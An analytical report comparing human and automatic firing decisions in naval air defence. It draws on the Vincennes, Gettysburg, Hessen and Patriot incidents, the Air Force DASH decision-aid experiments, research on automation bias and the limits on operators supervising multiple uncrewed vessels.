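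The senior officers disagreed about whether accurate reports would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data, and Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the altitude report had been decisive. He argued that even without the errors, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, was heading for his ship during a gunfight and was not answering warnings. Crowe had misdescribed the incident in public before reviewing it, but his argument reflects a real limit of Aegis, which could measure height and speed accurately but could not tell an Airbus from an F-14.

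Whether an automatic setting would have fired on Flight 655 depends on the rules the crew had entered. One of the ship's published rules automatically labelled contacts flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots as "assumed enemy". A firing rule with the same limits would not have covered Flight 655, which was flying at a third of the minimum speed. But a captain worried about Iranian F-14s would have needed a much lower minimum, because they patrolled at 350 to 400 knots. An Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots. If the rule had covered any inbound aircraft at that speed that sent no friendly reply, *Vincennes* would have shot down the airliner even without a false report of a dive. The ship might also have fired at 20 miles, where Rogers held fire.

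A more careful rule could have excluded climbing aircraft inside an airway, but an attacker who knew about the exception could have exploited it. Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed commercial routes and used civil IFF codes, according to the US Department of Defense inquiry.

### USS Sides, 18 miles away

The frigate USS *Sides* tracked the same aircraft, and her captain, Commander David Carlson, judged it was not a threat. He based this on past experience, how far from *Sides* the aircraft would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the lack of radar emissions. He noted an altitude of about 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft.

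Two of his sailors went further and identified the contact as an Iranian airliner. They said they had told the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another observer recalled growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft in the ship's combat information centre. The *Sides* crew had heard *Vincennes* wrongly call the contact an F-14 but still reached a different conclusion.

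The comparison is unfair to *Vincennes* because the aircraft was flying straight towards her but past *Sides*, and only Rogers was in a gunfight. *Sides* also did nothing to stop the shot. The timeline records no message telling *Vincennes* that Carlson thought the aircraft harmless, and *Sides* broadcast the last warning to the aircraft on the civilian distress frequency.

Carlson later publicly criticised the cruiser. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reports his claim that other officers had nicknamed it "Robo Cruiser" for its aggressive behaviour. He wrote that more than a year after the shootdown, knowing the outcome. His assessment on the day is stronger evidence, because investigators took his account within weeks and the tapes support the altitude he gave.

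### What the Navy learned from simulated crews

The Navy set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), in response to the *Stark* and *Vincennes* incidents. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) treats the two incidents as opposite errors, since the crew of *Stark* failed to act against a hostile aircraft and the crew of *Vincennes* fired at a harmless one. Telling crews to be more cautious, or more aggressive, would reduce one error but increase the other.

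The researchers put experienced officers through ambiguous air-defence scenarios in a six-station simulator of an Aegis combat information centre. About twelve variables help an officer judge a contact, and Hutchins and colleagues explain that two or three are rarely enough. For example, crews generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000 feet, but altitudes in between are little help. Flight 655 was at 13,500 feet when the missile hit it. With several contacts on the screen and a dozen changing values for each, no officer can remember them all.

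*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, reports that most of the errors documented in early trials were omissions. Officers failed to take defensive measures or skipped steps that the rules of engagement required, and some overlooked an important contact. The overloaded officers in the simulator therefore tended to fail as *Stark*'s crew had, by doing too little. The paper also cites an experiment in which trained naval personnel showed confirmation bias, favouring evidence that supported what they already believed. The *Vincennes* shootdown shows how that bias can turn an early misidentification into a decision to fire.

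Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) concluded in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that existing equipment served experienced officers poorly. The team built a prototype with six display modules. One plotted a contact's height, speed, course and range over time, so an officer could quickly see whether it was climbing. Another listed the evidence for and against the contact being a threat, and the assumptions each conclusion required. A third showed the earliest and latest times each warning or defensive step would work. Officers could always call up the raw data, because those who tried earlier versions wanted to see it before deciding to engage.

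Hutchins and colleagues report that the prototype significantly improved experienced officers' decisions, but they leave the evaluation to a companion paper and do not give the size of the improvement. Their summary therefore cannot be used to estimate how many wrong shots such a display would prevent. The design does address specific failures on *Vincennes*. A plot of altitude would have contradicted the coordinator's reports, and a list of evidence would have kept reminding Rogers that the aircraft might be an airliner.

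### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Better displays help only if the data behind them is sound. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group in the Red Sea. US aircraft had struck the Houthis in Yemen the evening before, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. *Gettysburg*'s crew then mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for cruise missiles and fired two missiles at them.

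TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation at length, describes the attack from the cockpits. The first crew watched the missile change course towards them and ejected before it hit. Rescuers recovered both crew members. The pilot of a second jet switched on his afterburners, saw a second missile's motor burn out and felt his aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. Air Force Times reports that *Gettysburg* also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

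Several systems that should have identified the jets had failed or were working badly. *Gettysburg*'s IFF equipment had intermittent faults, including old replies that stayed on the screen and replies that did not match tracks from the group's shared radar network. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and down for about three hours that evening. The radar on the early-warning aircraft also had problems. *Gettysburg* had restricted its main radar while a helicopter landed, and restored full coverage only shortly before it fired.

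The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, and this made the missing replies misleading. Suppose that 10% of the unidentified contacts approaching a carrier are missiles, and that a missile never sends a friendly reply. If working IFF misses only 2% of friendly aircraft, the chance that a silent contact is a missile is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 85%

If faulty equipment misses 60% of friendly aircraft, the chance falls to about 16%. These figures are invented, but they show why a crew needs to know both what its equipment reports and how well it is working.

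The crew also lacked information that might have made up for the faults. *Gettysburg* had not taken part in planning the strike. A late change assigned more of the jets to defending the strike group, and the ship's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned, and observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had landed. The investigators traced part of this confusion to a lack of practice together, since *Gettysburg* had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days.

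People outside the cruiser noticed the error quickly but did not stop it. According to Air Force Times, the strike group's lawyer saw friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard. *Gettysburg* fired both missiles within about a minute, so a prompt order would probably have come too late for the first jet but might have protected the second.

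The *Gettysburg* investigators concluded that Captain Hodges's decision was "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him the following month. The investigators judged the decision against all the information available to him and what he could have understood and corrected beforehand. The *Vincennes* reviewers had judged Rogers mainly by what his crew told him. Under the later standard, they would have had to give more weight to the correct altitude on the consoles around him.

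*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues who challenge a mistake. It omits the faulty IFF and data link, which makes the incident look more like a simple human failure than it does in the fuller accounts. Officials told TWZ that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and that the IFF problem had also affected other ships.

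It is unclear whether Auto-Special would have held fire, because it would have had the same missing replies and "unknown" labels. A rule limited to fast cruise missiles might have spared the jets, because aircraft slow down to land. But the Houthis were also sending slow drones, and a rule broad enough to cover those could have matched a Super Hornet approaching the carrier. The software would then have had no basis for treating the third jet differently from the first two. Air Force Times does not explain why the crew held fire on the third jet, so that decision cannot be confidently credited to human judgement.

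### The frigate Hessen and the wider Red Sea record

In February 2024, the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea. The drone survived only because both missed. According to press reports, it was not sending an IFF signal, and the Germans had asked their allies about it before firing but found nobody who recognised it. If so, the crew rightly looked for information beyond the ship's sensors, but the answer misled them. An automatic setting with the same track would probably have fired too, without asking.

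It is difficult to say how common such errors are. Air Force Times cites a chart in the *Gettysburg* investigation showing that the Houthis had tried to engage US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The one known incident in which a US ship fired at friendly aircraft seems rare compared with that total, but the total counts Houthi attempts rather than engagements by US ships, and it excludes *Hessen*.

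The denominator for an error rate would have to be the number of friendly and civilian contacts that crews assessed while they were ready to fire. Carriers launch and recover aircraft day after day, so crews must have correctly held fire on a very large number of contacts. There is no public total of those decisions and no comparable record for ships firing automatically in the same airspace. The Red Sea campaign therefore can't show whether people or software make fewer mistakes.

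### Errors that automation would avoid, share or add

Sorting the errors by their cause is more informative than counting the incidents.

| Error | Where it happened | Effect of automatic firing |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting an aircraft with another's IFF reply | *Vincennes* | Avoids it, since the computer never attached the reply to the airliner |
| Reporting a climb as a descent | *Vincennes* | Avoids it, since the radar measured the climb correctly |
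| Labelling all contacts from Iran "assumed enemy" | *Vincennes* | Shares it if the firing rule uses the label |
| Treating a missing friendly reply as a sign of attack | *Gettysburg* and, on press accounts, *Hessen* | Shares it unless the software detects the fault or the drone's owner identifies it |
| Firing as soon as a contact meets the preset limits | None of the three | Adds it, since nobody pauses to reconsider |
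| Repeating one software fault across many ships | Possible with the IFF fault found after *Gettysburg* | Adds it, since every ship may fire on the same bad data |

Automation would have helped most with the errors on *Vincennes* that arose between the console and the captain, but the crew could have had much of this help without letting the software fire. The US Department of Defense inquiry recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF display follow the selected aircraft. Software could also raise an alarm when an officer is about to fire at a supposedly attacking aircraft that is climbing. Such checks take almost no time, but crews who come to depend on them may stop looking for errors that the software cannot detect. Experiments on automation bias examine this problem directly.

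The shared errors are harder to remove because they begin before the firing decision. The "assumed enemy" label came from written guidance to the force, and Crist ordered his staff to correct that guidance. Software would have applied it more consistently than a crew, even to airliners. On *Gettysburg*, a computer that monitored its own IFF equipment for faults could have given less weight to a missing reply. The crew could have done the same if someone had told them about the fault.

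The most serious risk that automatic firing adds comes from faults shared by many ships. Two ships applying the same rule to the same bad data will both fire, whereas two crews looking at the same bad display may still disagree, as the crews of *Sides* and *Vincennes* did about the same aircraft. Navy officials said they had found several software problems in Aegis during the Red Sea fighting, in which more than 30 US surface ships had taken part. Such a fault may mislead people who approve each shot, but with automatic firing nobody would have a chance to notice that something was wrong before the first missile left.

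### What people can add

A crew can use information that never passes through the ship's sensors. The clearest naval example is Carlson on *Sides*, who drew on his knowledge of how Iranian aircraft had behaved before and what an F-14 could do to a ship. An airline schedule, a phone call to an ally or a shouted warning can serve the same purpose, but each failed in one of the cases above: the schedule on *Vincennes*, the enquiry by *Hessen* and the radio call to *Gettysburg*. Software could check an airline timetable faster than a sailor in a dark room if someone kept the timetable current and entered the delays, but it would have more trouble interpreting an unexpected radio call telling the ship to stop.

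People can also suspect deception, as the officers on *Vincennes* did. They knew that an attacker could switch off his radar, follow an airway or send a civil IFF code, so almost nothing Flight 655 did could count as evidence that it was an airliner. A silent radar could mean a fighter was hiding its approach, and a civil code could be a disguise. Human suspicion could plausibly help naval air defence, but none of these incidents shows it exposing a real deception and saving the ship, and *Vincennes* shows the harm it can do.

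The evidence is better for recognising civilian traffic. In the month before the shootdown, US forces in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week. Ships did not detect or assess every flight, so these figures do not give an accuracy rate, but they suggest that crews usually distinguished airliners from military aircraft without challenging them. The sailors on *Sides* who recognised Flight 655 were doing what crews in the Gulf had done all month. The figures cover only aircraft, and the incidents provide no equivalent test for civilian ships.

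Defenders of the human role most value a person's refusal to fire. Carlson had a fire-control radar on Flight 655 and chose not to treat it as a target. A month earlier, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, Captain Hattan feared that Rogers would provoke an Iranian warship into "doing something stupid" and recommended de-escalation. Headquarters agreed and ordered *Vincennes* to back off. Rogers gave a very different account in his book. The value of such restraint in a crisis between states is a larger question than one ship's air defence.

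In none of these cases did a sailor refuse a direct order to shoot. The closest example on *Vincennes* was Rogers's decision to hold fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, though he already had permission to shoot. Waiting gave the crew an extra minute that an automatic rule to fire at that range would not have. They used the time to repeat warnings to a pilot who, Fogarty concluded, was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. Several operators also rechecked the altitude, but nobody corrected the false reports of a descent before Rogers turned the key.

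## Decision aids that make the human faster

A decision aid is software that prepares a choice and leaves a person to make it. Captain Rogers on *Vincennes* had to assemble his picture of Flight 655 from spoken reports and crowded screens during a gunfight. A good aid would have assembled it for him, and he could then have accepted, changed or rejected its conclusion. Such an aid keeps the human in the loop and lets him give the order sooner. But an officer who receives a finished answer may stop examining it, and his approval then delays the ship's response while adding little.

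### Which seconds the software saves

A decision aid for ship defence merges reports from several sensors into one track, suggests what the contact is, ranks it against other threats and proposes a weapon. Aegis and the Ship Self-Defense System already do some of this. Newer aids draw on more data, and some show the reasons for their ranking.

The table divides the 20-second delay from the earlier missile example into steps. The split is invented, as is the saving at each step.

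| Step | Without the aid | With the aid | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the contact is | 8 s | 4 s | Resolving a missing or doubtful IFF reply |
| Judging how dangerous it is | 5 s | 3 s | Guessing a pilot's intentions |
| Choosing a weapon | 3 s | 1 s | Looking over the proposal |
| Authorising the shot | 4 s | 4 s | Settling on an answer and giving the order |
| Total | 20 s | 12 s | |

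Saving eight seconds can leave time for a second shot. An order given after 12 seconds comes just in time to fire twice at the fast sea-skimmer, provided it also authorizes the follow-up shot. The second shot cuts the risk of a hit from 30% to 9%. The margin is less than a second, so if the officer spends two more seconds looking at the raw IFF data, there is no time for the second shot.

The slow missile leaves the crew much more time. With the same aid, the officer could spend an extra 20 seconds checking and the ship could still fire four times. A crew can use the time an aid saves to fire earlier or to check more carefully, but it can do much of both only when the warning is long.

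How the aid presents its advice also affects what the officer considers. In a study of the Response Manager, a tool for naval air warfare, St. John describes a trade-off between generic lists of responses and lists tailored to the type of aircraft. A tailored list keeps the screen uncluttered, but it may narrow the officer's choices too far. On *Vincennes*, where the crew mistook an airliner for an F-14, a tailored list would have shown responses for an F-14.

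Cowen and Williams want decision aids to show when they are compensating for a problem. For example, an uncrewed boat's software might increase engine power to hold position while seaweed fouls the propeller. The boat seems normal until the engine reaches its limit, and then it fails suddenly. They propose that the software warn the supervisor while it is still compensating. They also propose a testbed in which experienced officers choose between two computer-generated strike plans and explain their choice, so that designers can learn which factors the software has missed. Their article is a design proposal with no measured results, so it gives reasons to expect better decisions but does not estimate the improvement.

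### What the DASH experiments measured

The US Air Force has measured the time saved in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants were mainly air battle managers, who follow a battle on screens and direct aircraft and weapons. In each two-week experiment, software teams built tools for one part of the battle managers' work and tested them in simulated combat. A larger experiment in 2026, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH), combined three of those parts.

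| Experiment | Task | People without the software | Software, or people using it | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what can be done about a contact | Baseline | Seven times faster | Machine errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Errors on par overall, with about 70% of one tool's answers valid |
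| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a full course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans usable | Under 1 minute | 97% of the best tool's plans usable |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes per tasking | Five or six taskings in the same time | No figure published |

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* reports that four company teams and one military team worked with American and Canadian battle managers in DASH 1. The aid helped the battle managers judge which actions against a contact were possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking it to rescuing it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the staff also produced three times as many valid solutions. They worked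 through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with the tools, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The size of the speed-up in DASH 2 depends on what is counted. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). In *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Breaking Defense used figures from Major General Robert Claude to calculate a 400-fold difference in time per plan. A commander carries out one plan at a time, so the 400-fold figure counts many plans that nobody will use.

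Having so many plans to review causes delay. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem. In practice the officer reads only the top few, so the software's ranking determines which options a person considers.

Claude said not all the plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, and he expected to need a human in the loop to catch them for the foreseeable future. A hurried reviewer is more likely to miss subtle errors than obvious ones. The companies had only two weeks to write the software, and Ohlund said a single correction would have raised one tool's share of valid answers from about 70% to more than 90%.

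*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account of DASH 3, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift. Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put the participants under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the computers retained but people forgot. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned and reformatted all its data beforehand, which a ship under attack could not do.

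The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48% covers the human planners as a group, so the 97% shows what a well-prepared tool can do and is a poor guide to how an average one would perform. Generating a plan was only one of 13 steps towards an order that units could carry out, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Neither percentage measures how many of the faulty machine plans a person would have caught, and catching them is the main reason for keeping a reviewer.

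In MASH, airmen and members of the Space Force used tools from different companies in one continuous process. The figure of five or six taskings comes from one captain, who compared the tool with his team's work a week earlier. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes the participants as both operators and evaluators who helped the developers improve the software as they went. That is a sensible way to build a tool, but it makes their assessment of it less independent. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data analysis was continuing and early trends resembled the previous results.

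The Air Force designed and ran these experiments and judged the plans. In DASH 2, its 711th Human Performance Wing collected the data on operators' performance and workload, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The wing's researchers have relevant expertise, but they belong to the service that is promoting the tools. The finding that software drafts plans much faster than people is very unlikely to depend on who evaluated the results, but the figures for usable plans might, because someone had to decide which plans counted as usable.

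### How much carries over to ships

An Air Force officer involved in MASH, Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth, called the tools "directly translatable" to the Navy. The claim has some merit, since a tactical action officer also weighs many contacts at once and matches weapons to targets under pressure, and the DASH 2 scenario included Navy destroyers among the available weapons. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the experiments for the Air Force Research Laboratory, argues in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a battle manager's mental challenges are the same in every domain. But her evidence came from a crew of airmen and Space Force members who were not defending a ship.

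The biggest difference is that the DASH 2 software chose a weapon for a target that somebody had already identified. The crews of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* had no trouble choosing a weapon, but each misidentified an aircraft, and faster weapon matching would only have led them to fire on it sooner. DASH 1 came closer to the naval problem because participants had to judge what they could do about a contact, but its published results do not include a misidentification rate.

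Timescales also differ. Cutting a planning task from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a large gain for a headquarters arranging a strike, but a destroyer facing a sea-skimming missile does not have 16 minutes to respond, and Aegis already calculates the firing solution in moments. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for using aids to plan fleet operations than for using them in the last minute of missile defence.

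Measured naval results are much scarcer, and the TADMUS summary does not quantify the improvement it reports. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a Navy AI program cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. That appears to be the Navy's figure for scheduling submarine construction in a shipyard, so it has little bearing on combat.

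### The US Navy's plans for its headquarters and ships

The Navy is putting much of its effort into its Maritime Operations Centers, where the Air Force results are most relevant. Fleet commanders direct task forces from these headquarters, which may be ashore or afloat. Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, who commands Naval Information Forces, said in April 2026 that AI in these centres would anticipate an opponent's actions and recommend courses of action to commanders (Taylor, 2026, *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*). CIMSEC's *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center* (2025) had argued for such tools on the grounds that watchstanders face more data than they can handle and that China is investing heavily in AI for command. It called for tools that support human judgement without replacing it.

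In July 2026, Hung Cao, the acting Secretary of the Navy, signed a seven-page *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*. It responds to a problem that Stuart Wagner, then the department's chief data and AI officer, described in Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025): ships and aircraft were collecting masses of sensor data that the Navy could not turn into new tactics or software quickly enough.

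The main measure of progress is Mean Time to Effect, the average time from capturing new data to a military response or adaptation based on it. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* lists five stages in between: collecting the data, moving it, classifying it and granting access, analysing it, and testing and using the result. The last stage may produce a new tactic, a software update or an automated capability, and feedback from its use starts the cycle again.

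The time an officer takes to approve a shot often has little effect on Mean Time to Effect. Suppose a ship records the radar signal of a new missile, and the Navy takes 30 days to analyse it and send every ship an update. Removing a 20-second human approval would shorten that process by less than a thousandth of one per cent. Quicker data links, security reviews and testing would save far more time. The officer's delay matters only when the effect is an immediate shot. The measure therefore reflects tempo far more than decision delay, and a navy could improve it greatly while keeping a human in the loop for every engagement.

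Judging performance by speed alone can also reward the wrong result. *Gettysburg*'s crew launched a missile very quickly based on faulty data, and evaluators using average time would count that as a success unless they also recorded whether the target was hostile. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, told GovCIO that the service evaluates its investments by operational effectiveness and cost as well as speed. He also said he wanted to compress the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) to "infinitesimally small numbers", which would leave no time for a person to orient.

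The strategy's most contested sentence calls for a wartime footing in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend. The Decoder traces the judgement to the Pentagon's broader AI strategy and says it appears in a passage about removing organisational obstacles. Read in that context, it is an instruction to adopt software quickly and does not authorise ships to fire without approval.

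It could still affect the firing decision indirectly. By the end of December 2026, the Navy plans to begin putting generative AI aboard ships and to set up an AI War Council. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that the council's task is to approve wartime changes to AI deployment rules in advance. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) adds that decisions about risk should move to the lowest level. A ship's officers may therefore receive less-tested aids and more of the responsibility for deciding when to trust them.

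Military writers who object to the emphasis on speed doubt that a faster recommendation is worth much to an officer who cannot tell how far to trust it, though none of them argues against decision aids. Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, calls the promise of decision advantage seductive but "largely irrelevant" to a destroyer's executive officer at sea. The foreword to Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that an advantage will come from systems that expose uncertainty and encourage critical inquiry, and that faster computation cannot replace military judgement. Claude's warning about subtly flawed plans is a practical example from a serving general.

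### When approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a person to follow bad advice or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. It could undermine the whole case for decision aids, because a biased reviewer still slows the ship's decisions but adds little human judgement.

The standard military examples are two shootdowns by Patriot, the US Army's land-based air defence missile system, during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and it received no valid reply identifying the aircraft as friendly. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry (2004) found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and that the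 Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready, although nobody had given an order to engage. Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, who approved a wrong classification, the people in this case do not seem to have realised that they were approving anything.

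Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, attribute Patriot's friendly-fire incidents to excessive trust that made a human-in-the-loop weapon autonomous in practice. They also list poor understanding of the system, inadequate training and too little time to deliberate. Together, these causes fit the evidence better than trust alone, because a crew that distrusted the computer would still have needed another way to identify the Tornado.

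*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis, a system that does similar work. The Army's training and doctrine encouraged crews to rely on Patriot's automation, while the Navy kept its captains and watch teams more closely involved in each engagement. CSET concludes that an organisation can encourage automation bias, or guard against it, without changing the technology. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because Patriot and Aegis crews faced different threats in different airspace. *Vincennes* also shows that a crew can keep firm control of its weapons and still misread its computer displays.

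Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, saw advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, though this overtrust levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If sailors follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse reviewers than no course. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, without a watch team or the threat of an incoming missile.

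Time pressure may make people rely more on automation. In a simulated missile-strike planning task, people used the automation significantly more often as time ran short, although how they solved the problem did not measurably change.

The broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Measured against the better of the two, the combination tended to gain when people were better at the task than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. Losses appeared mainly in tasks that involved making decisions.

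Human review can lower performance. Suppose an officer rejects 60% of a tool's bad plans but also 10% of its good ones.

| Share of the tool's plans that are good | Bad plans stopped, per 100 | Good plans lost, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 18 | 7 |
| 97% | 1.8 | 9.7 |

The officer clearly helps when the tool is weaker, but with the better tool, the same officer discards more than five good plans for every bad one stopped. DASH 3 may resemble the second case, since the best tool's plans were usable about twice as often as the human ones.

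This calculation doesn't justify removing the officer, because it treats all mistakes as equal, and some mistakes at sea are much worse than others. If a good plan takes a minute to replace and a bad one would destroy an airliner, it is clearly better to lose five good plans than to let one bad one through. But if the officer rejects good advice in the last seconds before a missile arrives, the ship may be lost. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined also measured average performance, which gives little weight to a rare disaster. They predate current AI models too, and better models would outperform their reviewers more often.

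### Training and displays that improve checking

Letting people see the machine fail has better support than telling them to be careful, which is unlikely to be enough. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant with the help of an automated aid. Those who experienced some of its failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. The group was small and civilian, but a navy could copy the method cheaply by giving watch teams simulated tracks with false IFF data or wrong threat rankings.

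The order in which a person sees the evidence also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion, for example by making their own decision first or by waiting for the advice to appear. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but people liked them less and the extra thinking took effort. A commander in a Maritime Operations Center could sketch a plan before opening the software's list without losing much time, but in the combat information centre the same step might use up the seconds that the aid had saved.

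Other displays help a person notice things without adding a step. In a simulated command task, software tracked the eyes of 25 military students and highlighted critical changes that they had missed. The students performed significantly better with the highlights and described the tool in interviews as unobtrusive. On *Vincennes*, a similar display might have drawn the air-warfare adviser's eyes to the altitude on his own console. It would have helped the crew of *Gettysburg* less, because they needed a warning that the IFF equipment itself was faulty.

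## One operator and many uncrewed vessels

The captains of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* each commanded one ship, but a person supervising uncrewed vessels may have ten, all out of sight, and several may need a decision at the same moment. Strachan, in *Team Players*, expects human attention to become a tighter limit than access to data as navies buy more of these vessels. Extra staff can relieve a busy operator, but they can't help when an enemy jams the communications link the operator depends on.

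### How many vessels one person can handle

Researchers call the largest number of robots that one person can supervise the fan-out. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, a Naval Research Laboratory paper, explain that it depends on the limits of both the robots and their supervisor. In its simplest form,

vessels per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

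Neglect time is how long a vessel can operate acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator spends on it before moving to the next. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other vessels the operator can attend to while the first runs alone. Adding 1 for the first vessel gives the total number the operator can handle.

If each vessel needs 30 seconds of attention at a time and can then run alone for 270 seconds, one operator can handle 10 vessels. If each can run alone for only 30 seconds, the operator can handle 2. Both situations may occur on a single trip, because a vessel needs little help in open water but may need a decision every minute among fishing boats near an enemy coast. An operator who set out with 10 vessels would then have time for only 2, possibly just as the fighting began.

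In August 1944, the US Navy used two radio-controlled boats packed with explosives for each control vessel to clear beach obstacles in southern France. Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* (2026) counts 54 of these boats and 27 control vessels. The boats cleared paths at one landing area, although one exploded and caused heavy casualties on a US submarine chaser. At another, even two boats per control vessel were too many because most of the boats malfunctioned, and Allied warships had to destroy some that veered towards friendly shipping.

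The formula gives an upper limit, since an operator with ten vessels in the first example would be busy every second. It also leaves out the time a vessel spends waiting. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) argues that any prediction should include these waits because they could lead to a system failure. A vehicle can be left waiting because the operator has lost track of it and doesn't realise it needs help. The operator also needs time to reorient when returning to a vehicle after several minutes. If that added 15 seconds to each 30-second interaction, the limit would fall from ten vessels to seven.

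MIT course slides include questions about the small sample in the Cummings and Mitchell experiment and about whether a designer should ever plan for an operator working at full capacity. Planning for too little work also has a drawback. In a long, quiet simulated mission with networked uncrewed vehicles, operators paid less attention as time went on, though their performance did not necessarily drop.

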